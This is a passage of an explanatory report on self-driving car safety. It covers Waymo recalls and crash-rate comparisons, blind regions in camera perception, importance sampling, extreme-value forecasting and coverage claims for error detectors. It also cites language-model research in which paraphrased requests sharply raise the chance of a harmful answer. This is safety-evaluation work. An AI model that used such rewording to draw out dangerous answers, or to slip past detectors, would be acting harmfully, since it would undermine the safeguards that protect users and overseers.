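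The cars handled most of the junctions and asked for help when unsure, but the number of requests caused trouble. A car's chance of getting a quick answer depended on how many others were asking, which a test of one car at one dark signal would not have measured. The share of uncertain situations in which a car asked for help would have been very high that evening, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem.

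### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's crash figures look much better than its recalls. Besides the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes, its chief safety officer claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (about 92 percent fewer) in a statement to The Robot Report.

In their study of 56.7 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues explain how Waymo makes such comparisons. They divided the company's crashes by its driverless miles and compared the result with a human rate calculated from police records in the same cities. They weighted the human rate toward the areas where Waymo drives most, and raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police, since robotaxi companies have to report even minor ones.

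All of these authors worked for Waymo, so the separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is valuable. Its 64 driverless crashes are enough for a fairly firm conclusion, because even allowing for chance, Waymo's underlying rate is plausibly between about 1.0 and 1.6 crashes per million miles, far below the human rate of 4.06. The Institute counted a broader range of crashes than Waymo's serious-injury figure covers, so its smaller advantage of 68 percent doesn't contradict Waymo's 95 percent.

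The human benchmark is easier to dispute because it includes drunk drivers and, as Koopman and Widen mention, older cars without automatic braking. A sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. Deaths are still too few to compare, because average American drivers would have had only about three in the 271 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026. Neither study's result covers freeways, where Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones, because Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after the data in both studies ended.

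Crash rates also leave out most of the recalled behaviour. Waymo reports no collisions from the closed-lane incidents or from those behind the original school-bus recall, so these incidents don't affect its crash rate, however often they happen. A car that passes a stopped school bus hits a child only if one steps out at that moment, so a fleet could do this many times before its injury rate changed. This weakens a reasonable argument from Waymo's defenders, that dangerous behaviour should eventually cause injuries and that injuries have stayed low over hundreds of millions of miles.

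### Resemblance to curated fooling images

Camera images would be the most useful evidence for the argument about natural adversarial examples. Waymo's filings on floods, freeway construction and school buses describe what the cars did, but do not include camera images, the classifier's confidence or any detector's score. They also do not report how many times a car recognised a closure or a flood and responded correctly. NHTSA has asked Tesla for video of each crash and a rendering of what the driver's screen showed. Researchers could test other models and detectors on those frames to see whether they fail too.

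The Tesla images would probably look very different from those in ImageNet-A or Natural Adversarial Objects, whose curators would have rejected a frame washed out by sun or dust. In the thickest fog or dust, a person might not find the car ahead in the same frame either, and then the image would not be a natural adversarial example.

The ramp-closure signs in Phoenix are a better candidate for a natural adversarial example. Such signs are designed for drivers to read at speed, and six cars drove past them. Waymo attributes this to a failure to recognize the signs, but its filing doesn't make clear whether the software overlooked them or confidently took them for something else. Only a confident mistake would be the kind of error that a confidence-based detector misses.

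## How blind regions can be found and bounded

Developers can search for blind regions without waiting for crashes, using simulation, statistical forecasts from small tests and their fleets' recordings. To claim coverage, they also need an upper bound on how often the classifier and the detector fail together, including in conditions the search did not reach.

### Simulating dangerous cases more often

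A simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. O’Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the cost of estimating a small failure rate to within a relative error ε:

number of runs ≈ 1 ÷ (failure rate × ε²)

If one run in a million fails, an estimate accurate to about 10 percent takes roughly 100 million runs.

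Importance sampling reduces this number. The simulator generates dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road, and a weight on each result corrects for the excess. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in real driving, q(x) is its probability in the simulator and N is the number of runs, then

failure rate ≈ (1 ÷ N) × sum of p(x) ÷ q(x) over the runs that fail

Suppose fog makes up 1 percent of real driving and half of the simulated driving. Each foggy run then has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, all of them in fog, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1 percent. If fog made up only 1 percent of the simulated driving, 1,000 runs would include about ten in fog and produce about one failure, too few for a useful estimate.

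The ideal sampling distribution q would generate only failures, but choosing it would require knowing the failures in advance. O'Kelly and colleagues approximated it in rounds, each time keeping the most dangerous runs and shifting q towards similar ones. They simulated two kilometres of a Californian highway with five other vehicles, with behaviour learned from recorded traffic. Their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. One of the two driving programs they tested used rendered camera images, so its test included perception.

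Commercial software fails less often, so its failures are harder to find. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in ahead. The simulator added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed. The researchers then trained a generative model to produce increasingly dangerous errors, and the truck crashed in 3.1 percent of 300 runs. A reinforcement-learning method caused crashes in 94.6 percent, but it used errors that were much less likely to occur and tended to repeat one pattern.

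Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the truck would crash on the road, because both methods are designed to favour dangerous errors and Warner and colleagues did not convert the results into a real-world rate. Four of the nine crashes caused by the generative model were also unavoidable given the truck's brakes, so the planner was not always to blame.

For a safety claim, a company needs an upper limit on the failure rate as well as an estimate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one by drawing a share α of the runs from the dangerous region and the rest from ordinary operation. No weight can then exceed W = 1 ÷ (1 − α), and with confidence 1 − β

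failure rate ≤ estimate + √(2V × ln(2/β) ÷ N) + 7W × ln(2/β) ÷ (3(N − 1))

where V is the variance of the weighted results. In their test of a car braking behind another, the limit approached the true failure rate roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling.

The last term matters most when failures are extremely rare. With α at one half, 10,000 runs and 95 percent confidence, it is 0.17 percent, so the limit cannot fall below that even if no run fails. The rule of three would give 0.03 percent for 10,000 ordinary runs without a failure. Reducing the last term to one in a million would take about 17 million runs. That is feasible in a fast simulator, but the method improves on ordinary sampling mainly when the tests produce failures.

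### Where simulation breaks

Importance sampling cannot estimate failures in a condition that the simulator lacks. If the simulator cannot reproduce low sun on a wet road, that condition adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is on real roads. The ordinary runs in the mixture used by Dietrich and colleagues do not help, because they come from the same simulator. The assurance company DNV, which contributed to that work, states in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the limit on failure probability holds only if the simulator resembles the real system closely enough and the assumed mix of conditions is right.

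Many driving simulations also leave out errors in which a vehicle misses or misidentifies an object. In the study by Warner and colleagues, the truck always detected the other vehicle and was wrong only about its position. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate a car's crash rate before large-scale deployment. It defines the behaviour to be assessed as that of a system "functionally sufficient and free of errors". A test built on that definition can detect that a car brakes too late for a cyclist, but it is not designed to detect that the car has mistaken the cyclist for a shadow.

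A simulator that renders images can include classification errors, but its results for the detector may be wrong. Yang and colleagues compared photographs from different sources and found that many detectors respond strongly to how an image looks. Such a detector might flag a rendered image because it is artificial but accept the same scene from a real camera, so its measured coverage would be too high. Developers can check for this by running the detector on matched real and rendered scenes, though only for conditions they have already filmed.

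### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Language model developers have a similar problem of scale, since they may test a few thousand requests before users send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, forecasts the worst requests in a large deployment from a much smaller test.

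The forecast uses a probability for each request instead of a pass or a fail. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request might produce 9,999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability, and convert it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln(elicitation probability))

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should follow

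ln(share of requests with a higher score) ≈ a × score + b

The forecast comes from fitting a line, with parameters a and b, to the ten highest scores in the test and extending it. For example, if the worst 1 percent of requests have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the worst 0.1 percent at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. On the extended line, it shrinks by another third each time requests become ten times rarer. The forecast probability is therefore about 0.002 for the worst request in 10,000 and 0.017 for the worst in 100,000.

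Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the sizes they tried. Their forecasts were too low about a third of the time, whereas a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution was too low 72 percent of the time.

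A tenfold error would be large for a detector, because it is the difference between 90 and 99 percent coverage. The forecasts also assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues extended them by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 100 test cars to a million private cars, with the mileages used earlier, would multiply exposure by 2,000.

Measuring the small probability that a prompt elicits a harmful answer takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates match brute-force estimates but need 10 to 20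 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples are enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. The altered model must be able to give every answer the original could, which they ensure by mixing the two models.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can change the result enormously. One request had an estimated elicitation probability of 5 in a trillion for the model Phi-4, and a paraphrase raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. A single tested request is therefore poor evidence about similar ones. To forecast a deployment of n new requests, they use

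chance that at least one exceeds a threshold = 1 − (share of requests at or below the threshold)ⁿ

A test of this method used 30 percent of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the other 70 percent. The predictions were accurate, but they extrapolated by a factor of little more than two. If no test request exceeds the threshold, the observed share is 1 and the formula gives zero, so a longer forecast again depends on a fitted line or curve.

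### Estimating failures without finding one

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a method that doesn't require finding an input that makes the network fail. The method starts with a probability distribution over inputs and approximates how each layer of the network transforms it. The simplest version represents the activations at each layer with a bell-shaped distribution and passes only its averages and covariances to the next layer. The distribution at the last layer gives an estimate of the probability of a catastrophic output.

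The group illustrates the potential with an output that is catastrophic only when 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active one time in 100 and they are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰, far too low to measure by sampling. But this estimate assumes the features are independent, and the same assumption made estimates of joint failure far too low for classifiers and detectors.

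In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from a model's activations. On small language models, importance sampling did best, and both beat plain sampling. The Alignment Research Center says its approach, which is of the second kind, has not yet beaten importance sampling.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced them, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's activation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu propose breaking a rare event into more common steps, so that a one-in-a-million event might become six steps with a probability of one in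 ten each. Their method often did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but Wu and Hilton's could do better when underestimates were penalized heavily. Coverage claims call for that heavier penalty, because a false zero would suggest perfect protection.

### What would have to hold for camera images

Of the three language-model studies, Wu and Hilton's is the closest to the classifier case, because their models give a fixed answer to each input and only the input varies. A classifier likewise gives the same label every time it receives the same image, so sampling it repeatedly on that image reveals nothing new. A developer would have to vary the scene, for example by changing the sun's angle or the distance to a pedestrian, and measure the share of versions that cause a miss.

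Another option is to score how close each misclassified image comes to being a miss:

miss margin = smaller of (confidence in the wrong label − confidence in the correct one) and (alarm threshold − anomaly score)

A classifier might give a pedestrian a 0.60 probability of being a truck and a 0.30 probability of being a pedestrian. If the anomaly score is 0.40, above the alarm threshold of 0.10, the detector catches the error and the margin is −0.30. A positive margin would mean that the detector missed the error. After suitable rescaling, the developer could fit a line to the highest margins and use it to estimate how often the margin will exceed zero in a larger fleet.

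The forecast is valid only if the test images come from the operating distribution and are nearly independent. If the ten highest margins came from ten consecutive frames of the same truck, the line would be based on a single event.

Misses would also have to be the extreme end of a pattern already visible in the near misses. That is plausible for fog, which gradually makes both the classifier and the detector less reliable, but much less plausible for a confident error on an unusual object. If one image in ten million shows an overturned truck that the classifier labels a bridge, a test of 10,000 images will probably contain nothing like it. The line would describe the fog cases and could miss the truck. Jones and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

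Someone would also have to know the correct label. Angell and colleagues use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and warn that such judges make mistakes. For camera images, the judge has to recognise objects that the car's classifier got wrong, so the judge is often a person. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated…* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates the cost of proving by direct testing that a car's perception is safer than human driving. Even on its most favourable assumptions, this would take 1.5 trillion labelled images and more than a trillion euros. Better automatic labelling would lower the price, but it might mislabel the same images as the classifier.

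### Disagreements in fleet logs

A fleet can collect likely failures without labelling everything. Its cars can save a recording when the radar reports an obstacle that the camera model does not, when the detector raises an alarm, or when a driver brakes and the software would not have. People then need to review only those recordings.

Disagreements between redundant sensors can also be used to estimate each sensor's error rate. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a statistical method for doing this without a record of what was really there. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) reports that such estimates were of the same order of magnitude as those from labelled data. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability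 Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to Waymo data. The estimates could be close, but they depended on the settings chosen.

The difficulty is an object that every sensor misses, because it leaves no disagreement to record. In the simplest form of the method, the estimate for such objects is

missed by both ≈ (missed by camera only × missed by radar only) ÷ found by both

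This works if the errors are independent. Suppose that a camera and a radar each miss 1 percent of 10,000 objects. The table compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.6:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by camera only | 99 | 40 |
| Missed by radar only | 99 | 40 |
| Really missed by both | 1 | 60 |
| Missed by both, as estimated from the log | 1 | 0.2 |

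When the sensors' errors are correlated, the sensors disagree less often in the log and appear more reliable, although they jointly miss 60 times as many objects. The correlation of 0.6 comes from image-classification experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, so it may be too high for a camera and a radar. Berk and colleagues include a correlation in their calculations but say that its size across different kinds of sensor needs further research.

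Finding these silent cases requires other evidence. If a car overlooks a pedestrian at 300 feet but recognises the same person at 100, a program that reviews the whole recording can mark the earlier frames as errors. Complaints can reveal cases that the car never recognised, as those from Austin's school district about Waymo cars and school buses did. Random audits don't depend on alarms, but they are very inefficient for rare errors. If dangerous errors occurred once per 100,000 hours, reviewers who watched 1,000 hours of randomly chosen video would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing one.

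### Restricting where and when the system runs

Once a company knows about a blind region, it can keep its cars out of it. In the earlier example, the detector caught 97.9 percent of dangerous errors overall but only 20 percent of those in low sun on wet roads. Out of 1,000 dangerous errors, it missed about 21, 16 of them in that condition. If the company could avoid 90 percent of such driving, it would prevent more than 14 of those 16 misses and cut the total by about 70 percent.

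Low sun is a convenient case because a car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, without relying on the camera that the sun is blinding. Other limits are harder to express in measurements. Dario and colleagues point out that developers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions of operation. The limits set for a vehicle may also correspond poorly to the images on which its model fails. For example, a classifier may fail on reflections that persist for an hour after the rain stops, when a clear rule such as "no heavy rain" no longer applies.

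Restrictions on driving in unusual conditions also don't cover ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Bad weather and other obvious hazards therefore account for only a small part of the total, but this doesn't show that unusual conditions are safe, since most driving is ordinary.

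### Detectors that use different sensors

A separate sensor can catch errors in conditions that nobody has identified, provided it fails on different inputs. Berk and colleagues give a useful approximation. When errors are rare, the correlation between two sensors' errors is roughly the chance that one errs when the other does. If a second sensor serves as the detector, then

coverage ≈ 1 − correlation

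A correlation of 0.6 would allow only 40 percent coverage. Reaching the medium band of 90 percent coverage would require a correlation of about 0.1, and reaching the high band would require about 0.01.

Gottschalk and colleagues tried to reduce the correlation between networks' errors in experiments with small images of letters, digits and everyday objects. Networks with different training data, designs and starting values still had a correlation near 0.6. Training the networks to make different errors could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made each network less accurate. Giving them different views of a three-dimensional digit, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, worked better, though the networks still failed together much more often than independent ones would. These are toy problems, and a radar and a camera differ far more than two views of a digit do.

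*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) observes that a monitor simpler than the main perception system can detect only some of that system's errors. Checking for missed or falsely detected objects requires a redundant sensor. The monitor in that study used sensor and plausibility checks to look for dangerous errors in position and speed, such as placing a vehicle a metre or more from its true position. Like a laser scanner, it would be of little use for catching wrong labels.

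### Remote assistance

A remote assistant can identify an object that confuses the car, but usually only after the detector has raised an alarm. In the low-sun example, even perfect assistants would not catch the 21 errors in 1,000 that the detector misses. They can make the response to the other 979 safer, for instance by getting a stopped car moving again before it blocks traffic.

Speed also limits their role. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 440 feet in the ten seconds a person might need to look at the images and answer, so the car must first slow down or stop by itself. The San Francisco power cut showed what can happen when many cars wait for answers at once.

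Staff can sometimes help without a request from the car. Seven Waymo cars drove into the same kind of closed lane in the Bay Area on 18 May. If staff had learned of the first incident in time, they could have kept other cars off that stretch of road. This would limit repeated failures at one location but not prevent the first failure there.

### Whether retraining removes a failure

When developers find a failure, they usually change the software, often by adding similar examples to the training data. The evidence is mixed on whether this removes the underlying weakness. Models trained on broad data now classify most of ImageNet-A correctly, but training on some of its photographs barely helped with the others. Waymo's closed-lane and school-bus incidents continued after updates meant to stop them, though its public filings do not show how much of either fix involved retraining a classifier.

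According to the Alignment Research Center, training on discovered failures has a general weakness, because even after a search team can find no more failures, users may send inputs that the team never considered. Wu and Hilton suggest instead training a model to reduce the estimated probability of failure across all inputs. That would help only as far as the estimate can be trusted, and if the estimate were zero, training would have nothing to correct.

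A failure usually covers a range of similar situations, so a retest needs to cover that range too. Warner and colleagues tested a method that had learned to cause crashes with their truck in one cut-in scenario, this time with the cut-in point moved five metres closer or farther away. All 200 runs ended in a crash. A developer who fixed and replayed only the original scenario would learn very little about the others.

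A fair test of retraining would hold back some of the known failures. Suppose a company has 100 separate incidents, trains on 80 and finds that the new model handles 12 of the other 20. Some of that improvement would happen without training on the incidents, because they were selected for fooling the old model and any retraining changes which images a model gets wrong. If a control model, retrained without the 80 incidents, handles five of the 20, the training on failures accounts for only seven of the 12. The company would also need new recordings to check for errors that the old model did not make.

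Fleet logs leave out most silent misses, so retraining on these logs can improve the classifier considerably while the number of silent misses stays the same.

### Wording a coverage claim

A statement that a detector "has 99 percent coverage" leaves out nearly everything that determines whether the figure is right. A more defensible claim for one condition might read:

*On dry city streets in daylight, this version of the detector catches at least 97 percent of this version of the classifier's dangerous errors. In testing, it caught all of 300 independent errors, which supports 99 percent with 95 percent confidence. The claim assumes that up to 2 percent of dangerous errors occur in situations the test did not include, and that the detector catches none of those. It lapses if either model changes, or if the fleet records ten or more misses in 500 million miles.*

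The 97 percent figure is 98 percent multiplied by 99 percent. The allowance needs evidence too, and the Good–Turing estimate can provide some by counting the kinds of error that appeared only once. A very large allowance would be safer but would make the claim nearly useless. He et al. describe the same dilemma in mathematical safety proofs, where wrong assumptions can hide rare failures and very cautious assumptions produce a limit too loose to be useful.

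At the error rate and speed assumed earlier, a fleet would need to drive about 900 million miles on dry city streets in daylight to produce the 300 errors needed for even this modest claim. With 90 million miles it would produce about 30, and catching all of them would support only 90 percent coverage before any allowance. Importance sampling could supply more errors, but anyone making the claim would then also have to state how closely the simulator matches real cameras.

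Of the two standards most relevant to such a claim, UL 4600 addresses it more directly. Liu and colleagues describe UL 4600 as providing methods for assessing an automated vehicle's overall safety case. It includes safety performance indicators, which compare a measurement with a threshold to test whether a claim in the safety case still holds. The limit of ten misses would be such a threshold. An assurance argument under ISO/PAS 8800 could include a claim in this form, but the standard's public pages do not prescribe the wording or the numbers.

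The limit of ten misses balances the risk of withdrawing a true claim against the risk of keeping a false one. If coverage is exactly 97 percent, the fleet should have about five misses in 500 million miles, and the chance of ten or more is about 3 percent. If coverage is 90 percent, the fleet should have about 17 misses, and the chance of ten or more is about 97 percent.

Those figures hold only if the company learns of every miss. If it learns of only one in five, the expected counts fall to about one and three. With a limit of four, the risk of withdrawing a true claim would stay near 2 percent, but the company would withdraw the false claim only 43 percent of the time. It would therefore need indicators that don't depend on noticing misses, such as the share of driving in each condition. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probabilities during deployment, and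 a detector's highest miss margins could be monitored in the same way. If near misses became more frequent, or the cars began to drive more often in low sun, the company could suspend the claim before it had counted ten misses.
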